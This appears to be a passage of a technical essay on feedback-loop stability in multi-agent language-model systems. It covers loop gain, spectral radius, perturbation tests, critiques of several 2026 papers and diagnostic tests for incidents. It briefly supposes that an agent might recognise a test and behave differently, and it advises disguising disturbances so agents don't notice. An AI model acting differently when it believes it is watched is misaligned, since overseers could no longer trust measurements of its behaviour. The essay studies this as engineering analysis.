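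The task itself helps to explain the alternation. A paraphrase has to differ from its input, but the input is usually a good paraphrase of the output, so the easiest way to satisfy the instruction a second time is to return to the earlier version. Wang and colleagues found that the models at first gave the earlier version a low probability of following from the later one, but within a few rounds this return was nearly as predictable as the forward step. The range of paraphrases that a model offered at each step also narrowed. Polishing a text, clarifying it and making it more formal led to similar cycles.

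Most of these loops contained only one model, but the cycle also persisted when four models took turns, and when the prompt changed at random between rounds, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one model's policy. At each step, Wang and colleagues generated ten candidates and kept the most probable, which favours repetition because it removes much of the randomness that would otherwise disturb a cycle. Deployed agents usually send the first answer they generate.

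*Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* also fed a model's output back to it, but its loops did not alternate. They were either contractive and settled, or exploratory and kept drifting, depending on how the prompt was worded. Together, the two studies suggest that whether a text loop settles, alternates or drifts depends at least as much on the instruction as on the model. What each agent keeps in memory can matter too.

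### Stable conversations that go wrong

Brainstorming requires drift, while a loop that edits a contract should settle quickly. But a stable fixed point can still be worthless for the task. In the Project Vend transcripts, for example, a shopkeeper and a manager settle into congratulating each other all night without selling anything.

A stable bad state can be harder to correct than an unstable one, because the feedback that makes a good state robust also undoes attempts to correct a bad one. In the invented warmth rule, suppose the conversation is at 5 and someone interrupts with a cooler message at 2. Each reply is then a little warmer than the last, and after ten replies the conversation is back up to 4. Wang and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tried to break the paraphrase cycle by changing prompts and models.

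It can also be harder to notice. A monitor that looks for rising message counts or growing variation would detect little when two agents exchange one emoji at a time. It would have to compare the content of the messages with the agents' task, as the staff at Anthropic did when they read the night's messages.

A conversation can leave or avoid such a state in three ways. A large enough disturbance can move it into the range of another attractor, a new policy can move or remove the fixed point, or the loop can end before reaching it. Anthropic's stronger prompts for Cash changed the policy, and the Opus 4 instances that stopped after seven turns ended the loop early. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* proposes alternating exploratory and contractive phases, so that a loop can search widely without losing coherence.

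## Many agents: amplification along chains and networks

Suppose three agents form a ring in which A's output goes to B, B's goes to C, and C's goes back to A. B multiplies any deviation it receives by 1.5, and C and A each multiply it by 0.9. A deviation of 100 at A becomes 150 at B, 135 at C and 121.5 back at A. The loop gain is 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.215, so the ring is unstable, even though an engineer who watched only C and A would see both of them reduce the deviation.

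The matrix of influences, M, gives the same answer. The whole group follows

x(t+1) = M·x(t)

For the ring, M has three nonzero entries, and its spectral radius is the cube root of 1.215, or about 1.067, because a round trip takes three steps. Deviations therefore grow by an average of 6.7 per cent a step and double about every 11 steps.

Weakening any one link by 18 per cent stabilises the ring. The engineer can reduce B's factor from 1.5 to 1.23, or reduce either of the others from 0.9 to 0.73. This choice is useful because B, the agent that amplifies, may not be the easiest to change.

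Adding a link can make the repaired group unstable again. Suppose the engineer reduces C's factor to 0.7, which brings the loop gain down to 0.945, and a colleague then lets A read B's output directly, with an influence of 0.3. The new loop between A and B has a gain of 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. Either loop would be stable without the other, but together they are unstable, with a spectral radius of about 1.13, because A's deviation now comes back by two routes. When all influences are positive and every loop passes through the same agent, the group is stable exactly when the loop gains add up to less than one, and here they add up to 1.395.

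### Chains of cars

If C's output no longer reaches A, the ring becomes a chain. No deviation can return to where it started, so the spectral radius is zero however strongly each agent amplifies. A deviation can still grow large enough to do damage by the end of the chain. If each agent multiplies the deviation it receives by 1.1, the deviation is 2.6 times as large after ten agents and 6.7 times after twenty.

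Traffic engineers have studied this problem in lines of cars. A line is string stable if a change of speed at the front shrinks on its way to the back. In a string-unstable line, a light tap on the brakes can grow into a traffic jam with no visible cause. Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven car models from the 2018 model year, made by two manufacturers. Adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the car ahead. The manufacturers' software was a black box, so the researchers drove each car behind a lead car that changed speed on a schedule, and fitted this model to the recordings:

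acceleration = k₁·[s(t−τ) − η − h·v(t)] + k₂·[u(t−τ) − v(t)]

Here s is the gap to the car ahead, u is that car's speed and v is the follower's speed. The follower aims for a gap of η metres plus the distance it travels in h seconds, and its sensor readings are delayed by τ. The constants k₁ and k₂ set how strongly it reacts to errors in the gap and to differences in speed.

Gunter and colleagues tested for string stability by analysing identical cars on a circular road, where the first car follows the last. If a disturbance grows on the circle, the same cars can't be string stable on a straight road. All seven models failed the test at both the shortest and longest following distances the driver can select.

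The researchers then put seven cars of one model behind a lead car at 50 mph, with the shortest following distance. The lead car slowed by 6 mph, and each follower braked harder than the one in front. The seventh slowed by 25 mph, which took it below the minimum speed for its cruise control, and the system handed control back to the driver. The slowdown grew by a factor of about 1.23 per car. The fitted model had slightly underestimated the drop, predicting 21 mph, or a factor of 1.20 per car.

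Each of these cars is stable in the ordinary sense. The fitted model of the car in the road test settles at the right gap behind a leader at constant speed. When the leader's speed varies, the fitted constants imply that the car enlarges a speed wave with a period of 35 seconds by a factor of about 1.28, but shrinks any wave with a period shorter than about 19 seconds. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, likewise found that a 2015 electric car was string unstable, but that lines of moderate length could still damp some disturbances.

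In simulations of the car used on the road, the disturbance grew much more slowly at the longest following-distance setting. Radio links between cars can make even short gaps string stable, but the cars on sale did not have them. The study did not compare the systems with human drivers, who also amplify disturbances, possibly more than these systems do.

Supply chains have the same problem, which economists call the bullwhip effect. Orders swing more widely at each step from the shop back to the factory. In *Ripple Effect Protocol*, language-model agents played the Beer Game, which simulates such a chain, but the game's settling times don't measure how much each agent amplified the orders it received.

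### Spectral radii for language models

Three papers from 2026 apply the spectral radius to groups of language-model agents, but none reports a radius based on measured responses to small deviations.

In *Contagion Networks*, Liu (2026) studied whether agents that judge each other's work pass on their preferences. Each agent had weights for five answering strategies, such as reasoning step by step or by analogy. In every round it wrote two answers, and another agent chose the better one. The winning strategy's weight then rose by 8 per cent and the losing strategy's fell by 4 per cent. Liu measured the strength of a link as the distance the weights moved over 20 rounds, relative to their original size.

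A distance is never negative, so this measure counts any movement as influence, even movement by chance. Liu checked for this by replacing the judges with coin flips. Links averaged 0.169 with coin flips and 0.149 between agents running on GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude. In another version of the check, coin flips gave 0.134 and three DeepSeek agents gave 0.202. Neither difference was statistically significant.

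The spectral radius was 1.39 for the DeepSeek group and 1.30 for the mixed group, and Liu classifies both as cascades, in which preferences amplify each other. But the matrix sets each agent's influence on itself to one, so the radius can't be below one, and it exceeds one if all the agents influence each other at all. Liu concedes that this makes the criterion "nearly tautological" and recommends leaving self-influence out, which lowers the radii to 0.39 and 0.30. Liu states that the classification survives the change, but both radii are now below one, where the criterion counts a group as stable.

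Leaving out self-influence is also an assumption, since agents retain some of their previous state. If every agent has the same self-influence, that value is added to the radius. The DeepSeek group would be stable with a self-influence of 0.60 and unstable with 0.62. The experiment did not measure self-influence.

Liu argues that the matrix as a whole still differs from chance, because coin flips gave a radius of only about 1.19. This figure is hard to reconcile with the others. Each agent in a group of three has two incoming links, so the radius should be roughly one plus twice the average link. This rule fits both real groups. Unless the links were very uneven, coin flips with an average link of 0.169 should give a radius of about 1.34, which is higher than the mixed group's.

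Liu also tested for a cascade directly, in a single run where all three DeepSeek agents judged each other for 20 rounds. The diversity of their strategies fell by 0.9 to 1.6 per cent, which Liu took as confirmation of a cascade. But diversity started at its maximum, so any movement of the weights would have reduced it. In a separate test, an agent with only one judge, and therefore no loop, ended 2.0 per cent below the maximum.

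Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, calculate a radius from the network diagram alone, before any agent runs. Each agent divides one unit of influence among its connections, so every nonempty row of the matrix sums to one. The calculation then sums the effects along paths of every length, multiplying by 0.9 for each further step. If every agent has a connection, the result has a radius of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. For a chain, which comes to an end, the radius is 1.

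A star with a central judge and a fully connected mesh therefore both score 10. The radius separates networks with loops from networks without them, but the normalisation removes the strength of the influences, so agents that copy each other's every word would get the same score as agents that barely react.

### Errors that accumulate without amplification

Parks and Alharthi compared each network's radius with the errors of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on a task that required 12 successive updates of a number and two other values. Over 100 runs of each network, the average total error was 2,094 for the chain, 1,241 for the mesh and 1,184 for the star, which is the reverse of their order by radius.

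They explain this by the fresh random errors that every agent makes, which the radius does not measure. In the chain, one agent carried out each update and passed its result on. The star and the mesh combined proposals from four agents at each step, and averaging four independent errors halves their typical size. The chain should then have twice the error of the others, and the measured ratios were about 1.8 and 1.7. All three arrangements passed the state through 12 steps in order, and the agents' contexts were reset between steps. The main difference was how many proposals went into each step, so the experiment provides little evidence about feedback.

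The paper also proposes a corrected radius, which multiplies the original by an averaging factor, and claims that it ranks the networks correctly. But the published formula gives the mesh a score of 10 × 0.5 = 5, while the chain still scores 1. Only the averaging factor by itself ranks the chain as worst.

Fresh errors complicate the third paper too. Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, models the share of false claims in each agent's output as

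H(t+1) = P·H(t) + ε(t)

where P contains the influences between agents and ε is the newly generated false claims. The paper treats a radius of P above one as amplification and a radius below one as decay. The experiments used six agents running on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, which answered 1,317 questions over five rounds. The results include no radii. They give an amplification factor, which is the final rate of false claims divided by the rate in the first round, and a reproduction number, which is the average total influence that an agent receives.

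Neither can replace the spectral radius. Suppose three of the six agents each influence the other two with a strength of 0.6, and the remaining three ignore everyone. The reproduction number is 0.6, which would suggest that errors decay, but the first three agents have a spectral radius of 1.2, so their errors keep growing.

A loop can be stable even if its amplification factor is above one. In a ring of agents under attack, Jamshidi reports an amplification factor of 1.18 and a reproduction number of 0.86. Both figures could be right. If 86 per cent of the false claims carry over to the next round and the agents add another 1.5 percentage points each round, a rate of 8 per cent rises to 9.2 per cent by the fifth round and eventually levels off at 10.7 per cent.

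The round-by-round figures look more like levelling off than a runaway. In the most harmful attack, which corrupted the program that checks claims, the rate of false claims rose from 8.9 to 11.2, 13.6, 15.1 and 16.4 per cent. The last two increases are smaller than the first two, whereas in the linear model a radius above one would eventually make the increases grow. Growth also slows under the other two attacks. Five rounds are too few to show where the rates would have stopped rising.

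The paper's numbers are too inconsistent to support finer conclusions. A rise from 8.9 to 16.4 per cent is a factor of 1.84, but the paper reports an amplification factor of 1.45 for this attack. For agents that were not under attack, one table gives a reproduction number of 0.34 and another gives 0.04.

### Large growth in a stable group

Even a correctly measured spectral radius below one guarantees only that small deviations eventually die out. Suppose a planning agent and a purchasing agent each keep 0.9 of their own previous deviation at each step. The purchasing agent also adds the planner's full deviation to its own, but the planner ignores the purchasing agent. Because influence runs only one way, there is no loop between them, and the spectral radius is 0.9.

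| Step | Planner's deviation | Purchasing agent's deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 90 | 100 |
| 5 | 59 | 328 |
| 9 | 39 | 387 |
| 20 | 12 | 270 |
| 35 | 3 | 97 |

The purchasing agent's deviation grows to nearly four times the original disturbance and takes 35 steps to fall below it. Jamshidi bounds the size of the deviations after t steps by their original size times the radius to the power t. This pair exceeds that bound, which at step 9 is only 39, a tenth of what the purchasing agent reaches. The bound holds when influence is mutual, as Itkin assumed for his debating agents.

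Temporary growth matters because real systems have limits. In the linear model, every car in the road test would eventually have matched the leader's new speed, but the seventh car's cruise control switched off before that happened. A group of agents may similarly exhaust a budget or trigger an irreversible action before its deviations shrink.

An engineer can check for this by computing the largest singular value of M, which is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the total size of the deviations, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. If this value is below one, the total size never grows. For the planner and the purchasing agent, it is about 1.53.

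Parks and Alharthi use a related quantity, the condition number, which is the most that a matrix can stretch a pattern divided by the least. It was about 10 for the chain, 13 for the mesh and 29 for the star. To test it, they added 15 to the number that the agents were tracking and measured how far the final result moved. It moved by 238, 247 and 444 respectively, which is the predicted order. But a random ranking of three networks would be right one time in six, and the results for the chain and the mesh were too close to tell apart.

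### Loops with no fixed point

The eigenvalue test also assumes that there is a fixed point to return to. *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing* (Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong, 2002) describes a group of networks that has none, called the "bad gadget". The networks that make up the internet are run separately, and each chooses its routes based on its own preferences and the routes its neighbours announce.

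In the bad gadget, three networks surround a destination. Each can reach it directly, but prefers to go through the next network clockwise if that network is using its own direct link. Suppose network 1 goes direct. Network 3 then goes through network 1. Since network 3 isn't using its direct link, network 2 goes direct. But then network 1 prefers to go through network 2, which contradicts the assumption. Assuming that network 1 goes through network 2 leads to a similar contradiction.

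Whatever routes the three networks are using, at least one of them has a reason to switch. If they update one at a time, they can return to the same arrangement after six changes and repeat the cycle. The two agents on the 5G network could also produce a cycle by acting simultaneously, but a single move out of turn could end it. Neither faster messages nor a different order of updates can settle the bad gadget, and limiting how often a route may change only slows it down. Adding a fourth network to the ring would remove the problem, because direct and indirect routes could then alternate around it.

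The difficulty arises because the agents choose between separate options. If agents instead adjust quantities within fixed limits, and their responses have no jumps, at least one fixed point always exists, although it may be unstable. Software agents often face separate options, as in the routing example. Suppose three coding agents are arranged in a ring, and each reuses the next agent's module if that agent maintains its own, and otherwise writes one itself. This system also has no fixed point. Each policy is reasonable, and measuring gain would not reveal the conflict.

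Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong proved that deciding whether a set of routing preferences has any stable solution is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large network. They also showed that if the preferences contain no circular conflict of this general kind, which they call a dispute wheel, the networks settle on a single set of routes.

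## Measuring gain and delay in agents that answer in text

An engineer can calculate the two booksellers' loop gain from their multipliers. Two language models have no multipliers to look up. They exchange text, and the same message can get a different reply each time. The engineer therefore has to disturb the loop and record how it responds, much as Gunter and colleagues followed a lead car to find out how cruise control responded.

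### From text to a gain

The engineer first chooses a quantity that every message has and that the replies depend on, such as a draft's length, the number of objections in a review or a rating of warmth. Itkin's numeric test did not need this step because its agents exchanged numbers. A poor choice can hide a deviation. For example, a disturbed draft may return to its usual length within two round trips but still support the opposite conclusion.

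Next, the engineer saves the complete state of the loop, including the agents' memories and any files they share, and continues it in pairs of copies. One copy runs undisturbed. In the other, the engineer changes a single message by a known amount, for instance by adding 100 words to a draft before the reviewing agent reads it. Write D for the size of the disturbance and d(n) for the average difference between the copies after n round trips. Near a fixed point, and if the agents have no memory, a loop gain of g gives

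d(n) = gⁿ·D

so d(1)/D is an estimate of g. The later trips provide a check. If the difference doesn't change by the same factor each time, the loop may have memory or a longer delay than the engineer assumed.

The engineer needs the undisturbed copies because sampling alone makes runs drift apart. Suppose sampling varies the draft length by about 80 words on each round trip. The difference between two copies then varies by about 113 words. This is more than the disturbance, so the engineer has to average over many pairs of copies. Larger disturbances are easier to detect but take the loop further from its fixed point. The drafting pair with the square-root rule, whose gain at the fixed point is 0.5, illustrates this trade-off.

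| Words added | Average difference after one trip | Estimated gain | Pairs needed for a margin of ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49 | 0.49 | 512 |
| 400 | 183 | 0.46 | 32 |
| 1,000 | 414 | 0.41 | 5 |

Testing only the largest input change gives a precise but wrong estimate of the gain. Repeating the test with changes of several sizes, in both directions, shows where the response stops being proportional to the input.

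The delay is the number of steps before the difference first appears in an agent's response. If responses overlap, the engineer can fit the recurrence from Itkin's model for several values of δ and keep the value that best predicts runs left out of the fit. Comparing a single changed message with a change that persists over many steps also helps, because the gain of an agent with memory depends on how fast its input varies.

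If the loop might run away, it is safer to test each agent separately with scripted messages and multiply the two slopes. This can miss anything that happens between the agents, such as a queue that delivers messages twice, so the result needs to be checked with the loop closed.

Some outcomes, such as decisions, can't be averaged, so the engineer can only check whether two runs reach the same one. The engineer measures how often a disturbed run ends differently from its undisturbed counterpart, then compares that rate with the stochastic floor, which is how often two such undisturbed runs end differently from each other.

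### Kaplanski's injections

The fullest published example is *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026), which studies one model that reads its own output. It mainly used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The model continued a text 30 times, and the harness added each continuation, about 600 characters long, to the model's next input. At step 15, Kaplanski replaced the continuation with a passage from late in another run, so that the inserted text would look as if it belonged there. The main experiment used eight doses of inserted text, from 20 to 400 tokens, with 200 runs at each dose.

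To compare the runs, Kaplanski computed an embedding of the last 4,000 characters at each step and sorted the results into 12 clusters of similar texts. Undisturbed twins ended in different clusters 34.7 per cent of the time. Disturbed runs ended in a different cluster from their twins 41.5 per cent of the time at the lowest dose, 20 tokens, and 67 per cent at the highest, 400 tokens. These rates were about 7 and 32 percentage points above the rate for undisturbed twins. A dose 20 times as large had less than five times the effect, so no single gain describes the response.

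Half of the disturbed runs ended in a different cluster from their twins at a dose of about 40 tokens, or roughly two sentences, but more than a third would have done so with no injection. Ignoring this floor would make the effect look much larger. The 40-token estimate is also imprecise, with an interval from 8.5 to 242 tokens, because the runs came from only five families of prompts.

The floor is uncertain. Kaplanski gives an interval of 31.0 to 38.6 per cent based on 600 pairs, but these come from only 200 runs, four per starting text, with each pair counted in both orders. In an earlier pilot, runs disturbed with irrelevant text differed from their twins only 22 to 26 per cent of the time, below the floor of the main experiment. Irrelevant text is unlikely to make runs agree more often, so the floor probably varies between experiments and needs to be measured in each one. The twins also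 shared only a starting text, so they had 15 steps to drift apart before the injection. Copying each run just before step 15 would have lowered the floor and made the effect of the injection easier to see.

#### Does clipped memory prevent lasting escape?

Kaplanski also counted lasting escapes, runs that changed cluster at the injection and ended outside their original cluster. When the harness kept only the latest 12,000 characters, the reported rate reached about 36 per cent with injections of 400 tokens. With the full history, it was 53 per cent at 400 tokens and roughly 75 to 80 per cent at 1,500 tokens and above. Kaplanski did not test injections of 1,500 tokens or more with the 12,000-character limit.

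At 400 tokens, the two loops differed only in their memory rule. The harness discards the oldest text first, so the injected passage would stay in the clipped loop until 12,000 newer characters had followed it, which takes about 20 steps. Only 14 steps remained. This contradicts Kaplanski's explanation that the clipped loop loses the passage after 10 to 15 steps and then drifts back.

Most of the gap was also present at the injection, when the text was only about 11,600 characters long, too short for the harness to have clipped anything. At that point, 69 of the 200 runs with clipped memory changed cluster, or about 35 per cent, compared with 68 per cent of those with full history. Of the runs that changed cluster, 81 per cent ended outside their original cluster with clipped memory and 78 per cent with full history. (The 69 runs can't amount to an escape rate of 36 per cent, and Kaplanski's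 own counts give 28 per cent.) One possible cause of the gap is that the clusters differed between the two experiments.

The rise at higher doses has a similar explanation. With full history, 76 to 84 per cent of the runs that changed cluster stayed out of the original one at every dose from 200 to 3,000 tokens. A larger dose mainly made runs more likely to change cluster in the first place. At 1,500 tokens a change was almost automatic, because the injected passage was about 6,000 characters long and filled the entire stretch of text that Kaplanski measured.

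A smaller test gives better evidence that the memory rule matters. In one condition, the harness stored a 200-token passage in the running text as before. In the other, it showed the model the passage for one step, then removed it and kept only what the model had written. The model, the instruction and the dose were the same in both conditions, with 50 runs in each. When the harness stored the passage, 70 per cent of runs ended in a different cluster from their twins. When it did not, 36 per cent did, which is close to the main experiment's floor. Some of the difference may come from the passage's position, since the harness put it at the start of the text when showing it only once. Still, an agent's response measured in one harness may not hold in another with a different memory rule.

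The effect was even larger in a loop that paraphrased its text and kept only the latest version, at 98 per cent with storage and 18 per cent without. But storing the passage in that loop replaces everything the model had written, so the 98 per cent is a poor measure of how easily the model itself is influenced.

#### What the experiment can't provide

The results also depend on how Kaplanski measured them. Under a stricter definition, which required a run to end in the same new cluster it had jumped to, the rate at 400 tokens with clipped memory was 16 per cent with 12 clusters, 10 per cent with four, and 39.5 per cent with a method that sets the number of clusters automatically. The number of tokens is also an imperfect measure of the disturbance. At 1,500 tokens and above, repeating one passage caused lasting escape in 54 to 58 per cent of runs, while a mixture of passages did so in 74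 to 79 per cent.

None of these figures is a loop gain. Measuring a gain would require starting from small disturbances and tracking the distance between twins at each step, but a cluster only records which region a text is in. The loop also contained one model rather than two agents. Models differ in where their conversations tend to settle, so a partner running on another model could change the response. A check on gpt-4.1-nano, also from OpenAI, reproduced the broad differences between types of loop, but Kaplanski did not repeat the floor or the main dose experiment on it. Both models are now old, and the procedure will probably remain useful for longer than the numbers.

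### Treating a model's failings as network faults

Engineers who control machines over a network have methods for handling signals that arrive late, get lost or contain errors. *Large Language Models in the Loop* proposes using these methods for language models. It treats response time as a delay, a call that times out as a lost signal, and a wrong answer as a disturbance of limited size. Engineers can then measure how long answers take, how often calls fail and how far off the answers are, and use those numbers in existing stability tests.

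The translation works best for response time, although an average can still be misleading. A model takes longer when it has more to read and more tools to call. This may well happen when something has gone wrong, so the delay can be longest when the deviation is largest.

Timeouts fit the control-theory model less well. When a call fails, a machine's controller can keep its last setting, but a conversation has no setting to keep. The harness may resend the message, and if both copies arrive, the other agent may respond twice. The failure then increases the loop gain, whereas a lost signal would only have interrupted the loop.

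The survey's treatment of wrong answers is the most doubtful part of its analysis. It defines a model's error as the distance between the setting the model chooses and the ideal one, and assumes that the controller's response is at most proportional to the size of the error. The limit on the error holds only with a certain probability, and very large errors may be more common than in a normal distribution. Even if only one call in 1,000 exceeds the limit, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of 1,000 independent calls will. The survey calls the resulting guarantee "a design template, not a theorem".

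The survey's framework also assumes that the model only adjusts settings occasionally while a fast, proven controller keeps the machine stable. Two agents in conversation have no such controller, and a message usually has no single ideal reply to measure error against.

### When the gain changes during a run

A measured gain may soon be out of date. As a conversation gets longer, a new message makes up a smaller share of what an agent reads. Kaplanski found that one dialogue loop became harder to redirect as it went on. The gain may also change if an agent revises its notes, switches tools or adopts a different strategy.

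If a loop has only one path and no memory, its deviation after several trips is the initial deviation multiplied by the gain of each trip. Gains that alternate between 0.6 and 1.5 have a product of 0.9 over two trips, so deviations shrink even though every other trip amplifies them. With more than one variable, switching between settings can make a loop unstable even if each setting is stable on its own.

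Suppose one of two agents leads and the other follows. Each keeps half of its own deviation at every step, and the follower also adds the leader's deviation in full. If the roles stay fixed, the spectral radius is 0.5 and all deviations die out. If the agents swap roles at every step, deviations eventually grow by about 46 per cent every two steps, because each agent passes on what it has just picked up from the other. Deviations still grow slowly if the agents swap every two steps, but shrink if they swap every three. The instability depends on how often the roles change, so measuring the pair with the roles fixed either way would not have revealed it.

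Eslami and Yu study such changes in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*. They distinguish five levels of agency by what an agent may change while it runs. An agent at level 1 follows a fixed rule. At level 2 it can adapt its parameters and memory, at level 3 it can also choose among tools and strategies, at level 4 it can rearrange the workflow, and at level 5 it can revise its goals. Each of these powers can be safe by itself if the agent uses it slowly enough, but together they draw on the same stability margin. For an agent that adapts, switches and responds late, deviations are certain to die out if

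γ − Lρ − bτ − (ln ν)/T > 0

Here γ is the rate at which deviations would decay if nothing changed. The agent adapts at a speed of at most ρ, and L converts that speed into a loss of decay rate. The total delay is at most τ, and b is the loss of decay rate per second of delay (Eslami and Yu write β). A switch can multiply the measured size of a deviation by at most ν, and T is the average time between switches.

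In their numerical example, γ is 0.609 per second and ν is 2.2. Without adaptation or delay, the guarantee requires an average of at least 1.3 seconds between changes of strategy. With b at 2.5, an information delay of a tenth of a second raises this to 2.2 seconds. If the delay exceeds about a quarter of a second, the guarantee does not hold, however long the time between changes.

Eslami and Yu simulated two cases with all three effects. In the stable case, the sum was 0.609 − 0.120 − 0.075 − 0.197 = 0.217, and the deviation died out. In the unstable case, it was 0.609 − 2.800 − 0.500 − 1.971 = −4.662, and the deviation grew. These cases are too far apart to show how accurate the condition is near its limit. In the equations as printed, the adapting parameter does not affect the simulated machine, so the simulations can't confirm the amount the condition subtracts for adaptation.

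Applying the condition to a language model would require values for L, b and ν that hold in every situation the model might meet. Eslami and Yu acknowledge that such bounds may be hard to verify. Their model leaves out the ambiguity of language and covers only one agent. They note that when there are several agents, different ones may control different terms, so no single agent could check the sum.

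### Agents that reason about the loop

A more basic objection to measuring gain is that a reasoning agent may not have a stable one. Bordeebook's program multiplied its rival's price by the same number at $100 and at $18 million. A language model in its place might notice that the price was absurd and stop, or decide that its rival would follow any increase and raise the price faster. It might also recognise that it was being tested and respond more cautiously than usual. In each case, the agent's response depends on what it believes about the loop, so a gain measured under one belief no longer applies once that belief changes.

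One measurement of an agent's gain doesn't guarantee that the gain will stay the same. But an agent that reasons still responds to a slightly longer draft or a slightly higher price, and an engineer can introduce such disturbances to measure its average response under present conditions. If repeated measurements give loop gains of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, the stability margin is shrinking, which is a useful warning even if nobody knows why the agents have become more responsive. The disturbances should be no larger or stranger than the variation the agents normally encounter, so that the agents don't recognise them as tests.

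Ordinary logs can provide a warning between tests. In a simple loop with a positive gain and fresh random variation on each trip, the correlation between one deviation and the next equals the loop gain. The deviations also grow as the gain approaches one, from about 1.2 times the size of the fresh variation at a gain of 0.5 to 2.3 times at 0.9 and 7 times at 0.99. A lasting outside influence, such as a busy season, can produce the same pattern, so the engineer still needs a disturbance test to confirm the cause.

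If an agent responds smoothly to small changes but abruptly switches strategy once a threshold is crossed, local measurements will miss the switch. They can also come too late. If the gain rises from 0.9 to 1.2 just after a daily test and the loop completes 100 round trips a day, a deviation could grow more than 9,000-fold in the first half of the day. The interval between tests therefore has to be set as a number of round trips, and a fast loop needs limits that work without waiting for the next measurement.

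## When the loop, and not an agent, explains the instability

After an incident, there may be no single agent to fix, because the instability comes from the loop. This is the case if each agent meets its specification on its own, if the instability persists after any one agent is replaced with a similarly responsive one, and if it disappears when the gain, the delay or the connections change but the agents' policies do not. The last condition is not enough by itself, because a rate limit can also suppress the effects of a faulty agent.

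### A pair with no culprit

Suppose a forecasting agent predicts a shop's sales and an ordering agent buys the stock. The ordering agent keeps a reserve, so it orders 1.5 more boxes for every extra box in the forecast. The forecasting agent treats recent orders as a sign of demand, so it raises its forecast by 0.8 boxes for every extra box ordered. With a = 1.5 and b = 0.8, the loop gain is 1.2. A forecast that is 100 boxes too high leads to 150 extra boxes on order, which makes the next forecast 120 boxes too high. The error doubles in about four round trips.

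Changing either agent can stabilize the loop, although the ordering agent appears to be at fault because it enlarges the error while its partner reduces it. Lowering a alone to 1.2 reduces the gain to 0.96, and lowering b alone to 0.6 reduces it to 0.9. Because the gain is the product of a and b, equal percentage changes in either have the same effect, and cutting either by more than a sixth is enough to stabilize the loop.

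Which agent seems to amplify depends on the units. If the ordering agent counted in pallets of two boxes, a would be 0.75 and b would be 1.6, so the forecasting agent would seem to be the one that amplifies, even though nothing in the shop had changed. The calculation shows which repairs would work, but choosing between them has to depend on other things, such as cost or whether a shop needs a reserve that large.

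### An unequal pair

Agents with memory can differ in how much they contribute to the instability. Suppose that at each step agent A keeps 0.9 of its own last deviation and adds 0.8 of B's, while B keeps 0.3 of its own and adds 0.2 of A's. Each agent's deviations would die out if the other stayed at the fixed point. But the coupled system has eigenvalues of 1.1 and 0.1, so deviations eventually grow by 10 per cent a step.

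Eigenvalue sensitivity is the amount by which an eigenvalue moves when one entry of the matrix of influences changes slightly. An engineer can calculate it from two lists of numbers. The right eigenvector, v, is the pattern of deviations that grows without changing shape, which here has 4 units at A for every 1 at B. The left eigenvector, w, gives the strength with which a deviation at each agent feeds that pattern, and here the two agents feed it equally. For the influence of agent j on agent i, the sensitivity is

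∂λ/∂mᵢⱼ = wᵢvⱼ / (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂)

When i and j are the same agent, the result is that agent's participation factor. Pérez-Arriaga, Verghese and Schweppe introduced these factors in *Selective Modal Analysis with Applications to Electric Power Systems* (1982) to find which of a grid's variables matter to a particular oscillation. The factors add up to one and do not depend on units. Here they are 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B.

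| Change to the pair | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| None | 1.10 |
| A keeps 0.8 of its deviation | 1.02 |
| B keeps 0.2 of its deviation | 1.08 |
| A keeps 0.7 of its deviation | 0.95 |
| B keeps nothing | 1.05 |

Shortening A's memory can stabilise the pair, but even erasing B's can't. The influences between the agents are still symmetrical, so cutting either one by 10 per cent has the same effect. Either would have to fall by more than 56 per cent to stabilise the pair.

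A's high participation factor means that changing A would be effective, but A isn't necessarily defective. Its designers may have wanted a long memory, which would do no harm with a less responsive partner. In the forecasting pair, which has no memory, both participation factors are 0.5.

### Forced and natural oscillations

Power engineers distinguish two kinds of oscillation in a grid. A natural oscillation results from poor damping. Any small disturbance sets generators swinging against each other, and the swings fade slowly or grow. A forced oscillation has a source, such as a faulty valve at one power station that keeps opening and closing. Operators treat a natural oscillation by increasing the damping or sending less power over long lines, and a forced one by finding and disconnecting the source.

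Natural and forced oscillations can look alike in a recording, because a natural oscillation that has reached its limits also repeats at a constant size. Changing the delay can help to tell them apart. At the stability ceiling, the buying agent would swing with a period of 10 days if its spending reports arrived two days late, and 14 days if they arrived three days late. Swings caused by a job that ran every Sunday would keep a seven-day period whatever the delay.

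A loop can also magnify a forced oscillation. Suppose a faulty agent adds 10 to a quantity on one round trip and subtracts 10 on the next. At a loop gain of −0.5, the quantity settles into swings of 20 either side of the fixed point. At −0.95, the swings reach 200. Disconnecting the agent ends the swings in both cases, but the loop with a gain of −0.95 will still magnify the next disturbance of this kind twentyfold.

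### Four tests, in order

These distinctions lead to four tests.

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Give each agent a steady input in place of its partner's live output | An agent that still swings or drifts is a source, so the trouble is at least partly forced | Whether agents that stay calm alone will stay calm together |
| 2. Run each agent alone on inputs recorded during the incident | Any breach of its specification | Whether the specification was good enough |
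| 3. Replace one agent at a time with another of similar gain and delay | If the trouble continues, nothing peculiar to the old agent explains it | Much, if the replacement shares the old agent's flaw |
| 4. Change the gain, delay or connections and leave the agents alone | If the trouble stops where the calculation predicts, the loop's parameters are enough to explain it | That the agents are sound |

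The tests that take little effort come first, and their results make the last one easier to interpret, and so worth running. In the mobile-network experiment, for example, the arbiter's effect is hard to interpret because nobody had run the energy agent alone.

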